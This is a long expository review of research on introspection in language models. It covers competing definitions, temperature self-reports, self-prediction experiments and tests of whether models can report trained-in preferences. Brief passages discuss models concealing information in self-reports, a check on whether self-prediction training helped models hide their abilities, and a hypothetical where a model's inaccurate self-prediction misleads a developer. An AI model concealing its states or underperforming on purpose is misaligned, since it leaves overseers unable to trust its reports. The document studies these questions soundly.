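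*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says he has a fever. His temperature caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

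They then ran the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 attempts per model. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, but three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

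In a second experiment, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and asked all four models to judge whether the temperature had been high or low. Each model saw the sentence, which could be its own or another model's, and a description of the prompt. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on another model's. One would expect this if they were going by style alone, because each style appeared equally often at low and high temperatures. A model that always answered "HIGH" for crazy sentences and "LOW" for factual ones would be right half the time.

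The result undermines the example more than the lightweight definition, which already requires accuracy. A method that is right half the time on a two-way question does no better than guessing. The method might work better with a model whose writing changes more with temperature. Comșa and Shanahan chose Gemini Pro 1.0 for that reason, but it was no longer available when Song and colleagues ran their test. Even if the method worked, another model could draw the same conclusion from the same sentence.

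### Comparing the model with an outsider

The next two definitions use that comparison as the test. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, say that a model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if two conditions hold:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and receives the same question, does not report F.

"I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to count as introspection, because it is probably in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on M1's training. If that training included many corrections of M1's multiplication, M2 could reach the same conclusion from them. If it didn't, the report might be introspective.

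This definition does not specify how M1 knows the fact. Binder and colleagues suggest one possible mechanism, self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then identifies some feature of that answer, such as whether it is even.

The temperature case shows that the wording leaves unclear whether M2 sees the sentence M1 wrote. An operator sets the temperature when running the model, so M2 can't learn it from M1's training data. If the question M2 receives includes the sentence, M2 can infer the temperature as well as M1 can, and M1's report doesn't count as introspection. If the question leaves the sentence out, a correct report by M1 could count just because M2 had less text to work from.

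Song and colleagues close this gap by defining introspection as any process that reveals a model's internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is essential because an outsider with unlimited computing power could copy an open model, run it as often as necessary and examine every activation, so the model would have no advantage left.

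The limit on computation also makes self-simulation a doubtful case. A developer who wants to know what a model would answer can often run the prompt, which takes about as much computation as having the model work out the answer internally. Li's *Introspective Interpretability*, which requires privileged access for similar reasons, treats simulating oneself and observing the result as something an outsider could do too. However, Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' experiments as evidence of privileged self-access in larger fine-tuned models, so they evidently don't think their definition rules those results out.

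Whether a system has privileged access depends largely on what the outsider is allowed to see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) limits the outsider to the model's input and output texts. The paper's analogy is hunger, which a person can feel but others must infer from signs such as facial expression. By that standard, the threshold rule has privileged access, because nobody can read the norm of an activation from the text. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it may have none if a developer can run the same check on the activations with as little computation. Song and colleagues also suggest amending their definition to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, and that exclusion might cover the norm as well.

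### Looking at how the model produces the report

Lindsey sets four criteria for when a model's description of its own internal state counts as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. It must be internal, so the state's influence on the description can't pass through text the model has already written. It must also come from a metacognitive representation, an internal state that registers a fact about another internal state before or while the model reports that fact.

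If a model says it is a transformer because developers trained it to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. The temperature report fails on internality because the model gets the information by reading its own sentence.

Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with another example. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards saying "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model needn't have registered anything about its own state before it said the word.

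Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" doesn't directly make the model say "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests an extra step in which the network detects something unusual. But the threshold rule could also produce that "yes", and Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

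Singh and colleagues reduce the requirements to two. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model produces the report from representations of its own task-related representations. They compare this with reflection in programming, where a program can use the values stored in memory and also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

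The definitions give different verdicts on the three cases:

| Definition | Stating its own name | Inferring temperature from its text | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | No | Yes, if accurate | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Probably not | Only if the other model can't see the text | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Depends on which checks an outsider can run |
| Lindsey | No | No | Fails only the fourth criterion |
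| Singh and colleagues | No | No | Has privileged access but no second-order computation |

### Is privileged access enough?

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the strong sense, a model introspects only if its report comes from a state that represents another of its own states.
2. If the input alone is enough to work out the correct answer, the model could have found it by ordinary prediction. Introspection therefore requires privileged access.
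3. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive does so from its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. A report that depends on internal states is therefore not yet introspective.
4. A state that reliably varies with another state is not necessarily about it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.
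5. The threshold rule has privileged access and could be very accurate, yet a direct causal trigger explains everything it does.
6. Privileged access is therefore not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is partly a decision about how to use the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues say that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally, by what a model can do. Their own objection, they say, is to the stronger reading suggested by a phrase like "introspective awareness". They offer no direct test for second-order computation, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

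Others accept a functional definition. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy, its tendencies to produce one output or another. Li asks that a model's self-descriptions match its behaviour or mechanisms, change when these change, and be better than those another model could provide with the same resources. Li would also like changes to the self-descriptions to change behaviour, so that training a medical model to say it ignores users' suggested diagnoses would make it less likely to follow them.

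A functional notion of introspection is enough for predicting behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant will reveal a customer's address needs a reliable forecast, whether or not the assistant represents its own states as states. The forecast doesn't require privileged access either, since one based on public information can be correct. Privileged access matters because it determines whether the developer gains anything by asking the model itself instead of another model.

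The mechanism still matters when conditions change. Suppose a rule reports an intervention whenever the activation norm exceeds 100, and normal activations have a norm of about 80. The rule catches an intervention that raises the norm to 120, but misses one that replaces the activation with another of the same norm. It also gives a false alarm if a strange prompt pushes the norm to 110. A real monitor of interventions should handle all three cases correctly. Singh and colleagues propose tests of this kind, and would also check whether the rest of the network uses the information, for example by hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. Developers can run these tests without settling what representation is.

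### Does introspection need a lasting subject?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models can't introspect because there is no subject to do the introspecting. Introspection takes time, so on this view it needs a subject that persists while it happens. People persist through psychological continuity, which consists of memories, lasting beliefs and desires, and the right causal connections between them. In a chatbot conversation, each step is a separate computation, possibly in a different data centre, and the transcript is the main link between steps. Zakharova compares the Assistant character to a character in a novel who keeps a diary, which may read like introspection even though the character doesn't exist and so can't introspect.

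Her second argument concerns what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry or bored, but someone who feels hungry can't sensibly ask, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that infers from a wild sentence that its temperature is high lacks this immunity, because the sentence could have come from another model. Zakharova proposes testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues' second experiment made much the same comparison and found no advantage.

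Zakharova also thinks lightweight definitions are too broad. They would count a network of thermostats as introspecting because it monitors its own states, adjusts itself and sends reports to the owner's phone, though nobody thinks it introspects.

One reply to the first argument, which Zakharova anticipates, is that a subject existing for only a single forward pass could still introspect. The usual philosophical account gives this reply some support because it limits introspection to current or very recent states, so a report on the present computation doesn't obviously need a subject who remembers yesterday. Comșa and Shanahan consider a related worry, that any model could continue another model's transcript as if it had written it. They respond by asking for the sentence and the judgement in one reply, which they treat as the work of a single entity. This response is less convincing, because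 even a single reply takes many forward passes.

The argument about misidentification is strong against reports based on text but weaker against reports that depend directly on activations, since those activations belong to the model making the report. The lack of a lasting subject also matters less for dispositions. A tendency to give in under pushback belongs to a set of weights running under a given prompt, and both can stay the same across thousands of conversations. A statement about that tendency can therefore be true or false, and useful to a developer, even if no person-like subject persists between conversations.

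### Ignorance and concealment

A model can give a false self-report out of ignorance or concealment. Concealment here means that the information reaches the process that writes the report, but training or an instruction keeps it out of the answer, whether or not there is any plan to deceive.

Comșa and Shanahan, Binder and colleagues, and Lindsey all require an accurate report, so a model that had perfect access to its own states but did not report them truthfully would fail their tests. It could still pass Song and colleagues' test, which concerns only how the model gets the information. Lindsey presents his criteria as conditions for demonstrating introspection, and allows that a model could introspect without showing it in its answers. Some of the older Claude models he tested were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Versions with the same pre-training, but with post-training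 designed to avoid refusals, did better, so at least some of the original models' failures came from unwillingness to answer rather than inability.

Post-training may have a similar effect on claims about experience. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) propose that it adds a permitted inner life, with traits such as warmth, to a model's self-descriptions and suppresses first-person claims to "unsafe" experiences that the model still readily attributes to others. The measure they link to this suppression had almost no correlation with model size in base models (r = 0.11), but a moderate negative one after post-training (r = −0.42). They conclude that these patterns reflect a particular training regime rather than fixed properties of language models.

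Suppressing a model's claims about itself hides information about the model only if the claims were accurate. A base model that claims to feel pain may just be imitating human text, so stopping the claim could make the model more accurate. Similarly, a model that has stopped refusing to answer an introspection test might just guess more often. Lindsey's tests include trials in which the activations are left unaltered, which would expose a model that always claimed to notice something.

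Sometimes neither explanation fits well. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, although it correctly said that "traditional language models" do. When they reminded it in the prompt that it was a language model with a temperature setting, it sometimes gave an estimate. The model could state the general fact but didn't apply it to itself, and we can't tell from the denial alone whether post-training had discouraged it from doing so.

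Researchers can look for concealment by changing the conditions under which the model answers. They can ask the same question about another AI system, compare versions of the model with different post-training, or remove an instruction that discourages a frank answer. If the model's report becomes accurate, even in cases where a stock answer would be wrong, the information was probably available all along. If the report stays wrong, the model may lack the information, or something may still be suppressing the answer.

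## Predicting one's own answer to a single prompt

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answer to a prompt, the most easily checked item on Perez and Long's list. In most later work on the question, researchers either reuse this test or dispute what it measures.

### How the test works

Suppose a prompt asks a model to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". The test then has four steps:

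1. The researcher gives the model the prompt on its own and records the answer, say "Fuji".
2. In a separate conversation, the researcher quotes the prompt and asks what the second character of the model's response would be.
3. The model replies at once, without any written working.
4. The researcher compares the reply with the recorded answer. Here "u" is correct.

If step 2 asked for the whole answer, the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and complete the phrase. Binder and colleagues therefore asked for a property of the answer, such as its second letter, whether it is an even number, or whether it is the more wealth-seeking option.

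A model can't pass this test with general knowledge alone. If it would have written "Everest", it should reply "v" when asked for the second letter of its answer, and facts about mountains don't determine that reply. But a model can still score well by always predicting its most common kind of answer. If 80% of its answers to number puzzles are even, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time. The score from this strategy is therefore the baseline to beat.

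### The 2024 experiments

Binder and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have long since surpassed. They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about its own answers to prompts from six sets, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, and choices about wealth and power. They then tested the models on six other sets, including lists of animals, MMLU questions, and choices between short-term and long-term gain. The properties the models had to predict, such as the second letter of the answer, were the same in training and testing.

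GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that rise may have come from learning to answer instead of refusing, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and a refusal counted as an error. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its answers.

In a more informative comparison, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples about the first model, then asked both to predict the first model's answers.

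| What the models predicted | The model itself | Another model with the same training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in to "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On the answer properties, each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself. More data didn't much improve one model's predictions of another. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

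A flaw in the design may have made GPT-4o worse at predicting Llama. The training questions addressed both models as "you", so GPT-4o had to learn to answer questions about "your response" with facts about Llama. The paper mentions early experiments suggesting that the wording made no difference. But in the discussion under their post about the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers said they had assumed this without testing it.

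Another result, on calibration, makes it less likely that the models had only memorised patterns from training. Calibration is how well the probabilities in a model's predictions match the probabilities in its behaviour. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, and a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" and "e" in those proportions. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no information about these proportions. Training still cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities for second letters in the animal task from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Another model trained to predict Llama had a gap of 21.3 points. However, Llama showed no clear calibration advantage on ethical choices, which are the closest to questions about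 values.

In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked it to predict anything, but they changed how it answered other prompts too. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore depended at least partly on whatever currently produced the answers. Fine-tuning on more of Claude's answers made models lose the ability to predict their own.

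### What the models could not predict

The successes all involved very short answers. When the prompt called for a film review or a story, the models could not predict whether the review would be positive, what the main character would be called or how long the text would be. On these questions they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

The sycophancy result matters more to developers than the results on second letters. Llama's tendency to give in was fairly predictable, with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o predicted it just as well from the same examples, so asking Llama itself gained nothing. Perhaps whether Llama gives in depends mostly on things an outside observer can see, such as how hard the question is.

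In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on predicting the effects of prompt edits. They looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the code's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such an edit would change a behaviour, using almost 24,000 examples about one of the two models at a time. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

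Yet *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear on a more varied task.

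Training in self-prediction also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge, although Perez and Long had hoped it would transfer broadly. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it. A control version, trained on similar tasks without self-prediction, scored 0.49. The trained model clearly improved only at predicting tokens, from 0.26 to 0.41, which is nearly the task it had practised. It did not become clearly better at coordinating with copies of itself or at hiding its abilities.

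### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. In the mountain example, some layers of the network would compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were answering the prompt, and later layers would pick out the "u". The researchers did not test this by examining the networks' internals, but it is consistent with the models' failures. The second letter depends on a single word, while the sentiment of a review may depend on a hundred words that the model hasn't written yet, and one forward pass has a limited number of layers to work them out.

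If this account is right, the ability is less like self-observation than it sounds. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation needs no second-order computation, because the model gets the letter from an ordinary computation.

A commenter on Binder and colleagues' post similarly objected that fine-tuning may just have taught the models to drop the hypothetical. They would then treat "if you were asked for the next country in this list, what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the next country in this list?" Models could already answer two-step questions like this without writing out the first step. For instance, a model can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. But they replied that any capable model can work out who the president's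 mother was, while a second model could not work out what the first would have said, even after training on thousands of its answers.

Both sides seem to be right, because the model may only answer the embedded question and still produce a true statement about itself that others find hard to work out. Transparency theories describe human self-knowledge in much the same way.

One of the researchers argued in the same discussion that self-simulation could also reveal values. A person can imagine the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would kill one person to save five, notice that she would pull it, and learn something about her ethics. A model asked whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option could similarly simulate the choice and learn something about its values.

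But one simulation yields only one choice, and a value shows up across many. To find out whether larger possible losses make it more cautious, a financial adviser model would have to simulate its advice at two sizes of loss and compare the results before writing anything. Simulating a choice also wouldn't reveal its cause. GPT-4.1 might correctly predict its dating choices without identifying the chooser's name as the cause. Lindsey describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which two decision rules fitted a situation equally well and models had to predict which one they would follow. Every model did only slightly better than chance. Self-simulation doesn't help models predict rates over many situations either, as Blandfort and Pawar asked them to do.

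A model with a usable summary of its own tastes could predict its review of a film without simulating it. As the commenter noted, someone who dislikes violent films doesn't need to compose a review of a slasher film to predict that it would be negative. The models' failure to predict their own reviews suggests that they had no such summary or couldn't use it. This evidence is weak because the example in the paper is an obscure and possibly invented Peruvian drama, and the prompt required either strong approval or strong disapproval, so the model may have had no relevant taste to consult.

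### Would a similar model do as well?

A fresh copy of a model behaves more like the original than other models do. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) measured this with 110 forced choices between short options. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, a fresh copy matched the original at 0.979, while unrelated models matched it at about 0.89. The copy had read nothing about the original and needed no self-knowledge to agree with it. When a copy read the original's description of itself, the match fell to 0.918.

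If a model predicts its answers using the same machinery that produces them, it will predict them better than a very different model would. Outperforming such an outsider therefore doesn't show that the model has any other information about itself. To show that it does, researchers have to compare its predictions with those of a nearly identical model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did so with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some of these were versions of one model, OLMo-2, that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The researchers began with pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. They measured a model's underlying preference from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

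ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers then asked the model questions such as which sentence is better English, and calculated ΔMeta, which measures how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. If a model can access its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows a twin's.

Models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers followed its own probabilities clearly better than those of unrelated models, but no better than those of a near twin. Once the analysis accounted for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. Song, Mahowald and Hu got the same result when models chose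 between two possible next words, even in random strings of words where neither choice is correct.

These results don't refute Binder and colleagues' findings. The 21 models had no training in self-prediction, and the questions were about English, not about the models. A model can answer "which sentence is better English?" well from rules of grammar, so it doesn't need to consult its own probabilities. The study shows that such answers don't draw on private information, but not what would happen if someone asked a model which word it would write next.

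The objection still applies to the 2024 experiments, because Binder and colleagues did not compare nearly identical models. Their closest comparison used GPT-4o, which they trained to predict GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company. GPT-4o levelled off at about 36% accuracy, while GPT-4 reached 49.6% when predicting itself. This gap is large, but the two models are too different for it to answer the objection.

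Later results look much the same where researchers included close relatives. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing itself, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its instruction-tuned version 77.1. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanations of its own decisions help predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. Those other models all came from different families, so a close relative's explanations might have helped as much.

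The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Lindsey's reading reconciles much of it. On this reading, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. If so, a developer can learn more about a model by asking it than by asking an unrelated model, but perhaps no more than by asking a closely related one.

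### Prediction without special training

Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before they could predict their own behavior well. *Me, Myself, and π*, published in March 2026, tested about ten models without such training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of an answer it has not yet written, predicts its verdict on an ethical dilemma, identifies which of several similar prompts led it to produce a text, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word.

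Across the tasks, models scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them (p = 0.021). But models that scored high on one task did not reliably score high on another, so the benchmark probably doesn't measure a single ability. The researchers also did not control for similarity between models. The clue task in particular may measure only similarity, since a copy that associates words in the same way will guess well without knowing anything about itself.

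The dilemmas are more interesting, because they ask for a verdict that the model normally reaches only after long reasoning. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas, for example setting loyalty to a friend against telling the truth, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly. They then collected three pairs of probabilities for options A and B:

- p, the model's verdict after written reasoning, averaged over ten runs
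- p′, its prediction of that verdict, made without reasoning
- p\*, its direct answer to the dilemma, also without reasoning

They measured how far the last two were from the reasoned verdict with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

KL(p‖q) = p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) ln[p(B)/q(B)]

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted what it would answer after reasoning, its predictions diverged much less from that answer, on average, than the answers it gave directly. The researchers conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour.

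### A prediction or a more careful answer?

The prediction prompt tells the model that it is about to reason through the dilemma step by step, and asks what it will conclude. A simpler explanation is that merely mentioning careful reasoning makes the model weigh the dilemma more carefully, and a more careful answer will tend to be closer to a reasoned one. The model would then have answered the dilemma better without predicting anything about itself.

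The paper's own account of the mechanism supports this. The researchers examined attention in another model, Qwen3-32B. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. Under the prediction prompt, attention in one late layer was spread over more of the text. Copying that pattern into the direct run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers, which leaves most of the shift unexplained. The researchers conjecture something very close to the objection, that the wider spread leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma", as written reasoning would.

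An even more mundane explanation could be the measure itself, because the divergence heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model's reasoned verdict is 70% for A and 30% for B, and its direct answer is 95% to 5%. The divergence is about 0.32, compared with only 0.08 for a 50–50 answer, which contains no information about the dilemma or the model. If GPT-5.2's direct answers were overconfident in this way, any prompt that made it hedge would have reduced the divergence and looked like self-knowledge.

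Some features of the design count against these explanations. Three models had already disagreed on the dilemmas, so careful thought doesn't obviously lead every model to the same answer. The paper prints two versions of the direct prompt, one of which also tells the model to think carefully. If the researchers used that version for the comparison, that instruction alone can't explain the whole difference. Models' overall advantage in predicting themselves also counts against these explanations, but that figure combines the dilemmas with three very different tasks.

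A fairer test would be to ask the model what another capable AI system would conclude after reasoning step by step. If that prediction came as close to the model's own reasoned answer as its prediction about itself did, the model would have shown no knowledge specific to itself. Researchers could also score only which option the model favours, so that hedging would not improve its score.

A developer would notice the difference when a model reasons badly. Suppose a model tends to talk itself into helping a friend cover up a crime, although a careful reader of the same dilemma would refuse. A genuine self-prediction would reveal this tendency to the developer. If the model instead works out the careful answer and reports that as its prediction, the developer will wrongly expect it to refuse.

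## Reporting preferences learned in training

Researchers can choose a preference at random, as a set of weights on features, and train a model on choices that follow it without ever stating it in words. They then ask the model about the preference in a fresh conversation, where it can't look back at its choices. Careful thought can't reveal the random weights, though it can help a model predict its verdict on a moral dilemma. This design comes closest to testing whether a model knows its own values, because the model is asked how much weight it gives each feature and the researchers know which weights they tried to implant.

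Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, applied the design to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They built on work by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned models to take risks and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more detailed than a tendency that a single word can describe.

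### Scoring two condos

Each choice in the experiment belongs to a named character. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos. Every condo has five attributes, and Macbeth has a preference weight for each attribute, from −100 (strongly against) to +100 (strongly in favour). These are not the network's own weights.

The researchers first rescale each attribute so that the lowest value in its range counts as 0 and the highest as 1. If ceilings range from 8 to 12 feet, a 9.2-foot ceiling counts as 0.3. They multiply each rescaled value by its preference weight and add up the results, and Macbeth takes the condo with the higher total. With invented numbers, one choice might look like this:

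| Attribute | Preference weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | −40 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −36 | −16 |
| Ceiling height | +100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +30 | +70 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +16 | +6 |
| Quiet | −70 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −49 | −35 |
| Walkability | +50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +30 | +25 |
| Total | | | | −9 | +50 |

Macbeth chooses condo B, although A is larger, brighter, quieter and in a more walkable area. A model that guessed from what most buyers want would get this choice wrong. It would also report that Macbeth prefers larger, quieter condos, when he prefers smaller, noisier ones.

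The researchers infer what a model has learned from its choices. Suppose two condos differ only in that one has a higher ceiling, by 0.2 of the range, and more floor space. Macbeth accepts that condo when the extra space is 0.4 of the range and rejects it when the extra space is 0.6. Somewhere between those values, his dislike of the extra space exactly cancels his liking for the higher ceiling, so the preference weight for ceiling height must be two to three times as large as the one for floor space, with the opposite sign. In the table it is 2.5 times as large.

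Real pairs differ on all five attributes at once, so the researchers use logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅)).

Here d is A's rescaled value minus B's on each attribute, which gives 0.5, −0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example. The estimated preference weights are the five β values that best fit all the choices. The choices determine only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every weight would leave every choice the same.

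### What GPT-4o reported

Plunkett and colleagues drew five random preference weights for each of 100 characters and gave each character its own kind of purchase or decision. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The weights recovered from these choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

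To report their preferences, the models saw the same kind of prompt, with two options to choose between, but answered with five numbers from −100 to 100 instead of a decision. The researchers averaged ten answers per character, each from a separate conversation. The reported preference weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions, before fine-tuning, correlated with the fine-tuned models' preference weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos and refrigerators explains almost none of the accuracy.

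The models clearly learned something about each character's tastes, but a correlation of 0.54 doesn't show that they knew how strong each taste was. If preference weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their signs alone correlate with them at 0.87. A model that judged only whether each attribute counts for or against an option, and was right about 81% of them, would score about 0.54 if it was equally likely to be wrong about large and small weights.

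In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report accurately by showing each one the correct preference weights for half of the characters. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own preference weights is about 0.80.

Reports also improved for preferences that nobody had implanted. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and estimated the preference weights that the models already used for them. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful to developers, who want to know about preferences that nobody implanted, but it is harder to interpret. Common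 sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choice and the report, so the training may only have taught the models to express sensible guesses more accurately on the rating scale. To rule that out, researchers would need to train a different model in the same way and check whether it reported GPT-4o's weights less accurately than GPT-4o did.

### Choices come before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, to follow the reports during training and look inside the network. They trained low-rank adapters on models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose according to the intended preferences, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended preference weights and those behind their choices.

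Few of the models learned to report well. Before the training, all but the smallest gave somewhat accurate reports, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. The training replaced common-sense choices with random ones, and the models' reports stopped matching their choices. Only the largest model began to regain accuracy. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices. The researchers have only a speculative explanation for this.

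The researchers then adjusted the training settings for the largest model and saved copies of it during training. An early copy scored 0.82 on its choices, but its reports correlated with those choices at only 0.25. A later copy scored slightly higher on its choices, at 0.92, and its reports correlated with them at 0.83, although none of the training examples involved reporting. A developer who tested only the choices would have seen little difference between the two copies, even though the early copy's reports were a poor guide to its choices.

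The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma 4, accurate reports either developed alongside the choices or didn't develop at all. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations on two sizes of Gemma, and the only runs that produced both good choices and accurate reports were of the larger model, which has 31 billion weights. In the other runs that learned to choose well, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower. A model may therefore learn a preference thoroughly without being able to report it, and its ability to do so seems to depend on its size and the details of training.

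### Where a preference has to sit

If an adapter adds Macbeth's taste for high ceilings at layer 49, but the layers that turn preferences into words are around layer 38, the taste can still influence the choice but enters too late to influence the report. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the early copy.

The researchers tested the idea by switching off the adapter in more and more layers. In the copy from later in training, choices and reports depended on parts of the adapter five or six layers closer to the input, out of 64, than in the early copy. The preferences had apparently moved towards the input during training, and the researchers don't know why.

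In a second test, researchers changed where a model could store its preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and couldn't report its preferences accurately when training could change all of them. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers left the correlation near zero or below it, so having fewer trainable layers doesn't by itself explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled the location directly.

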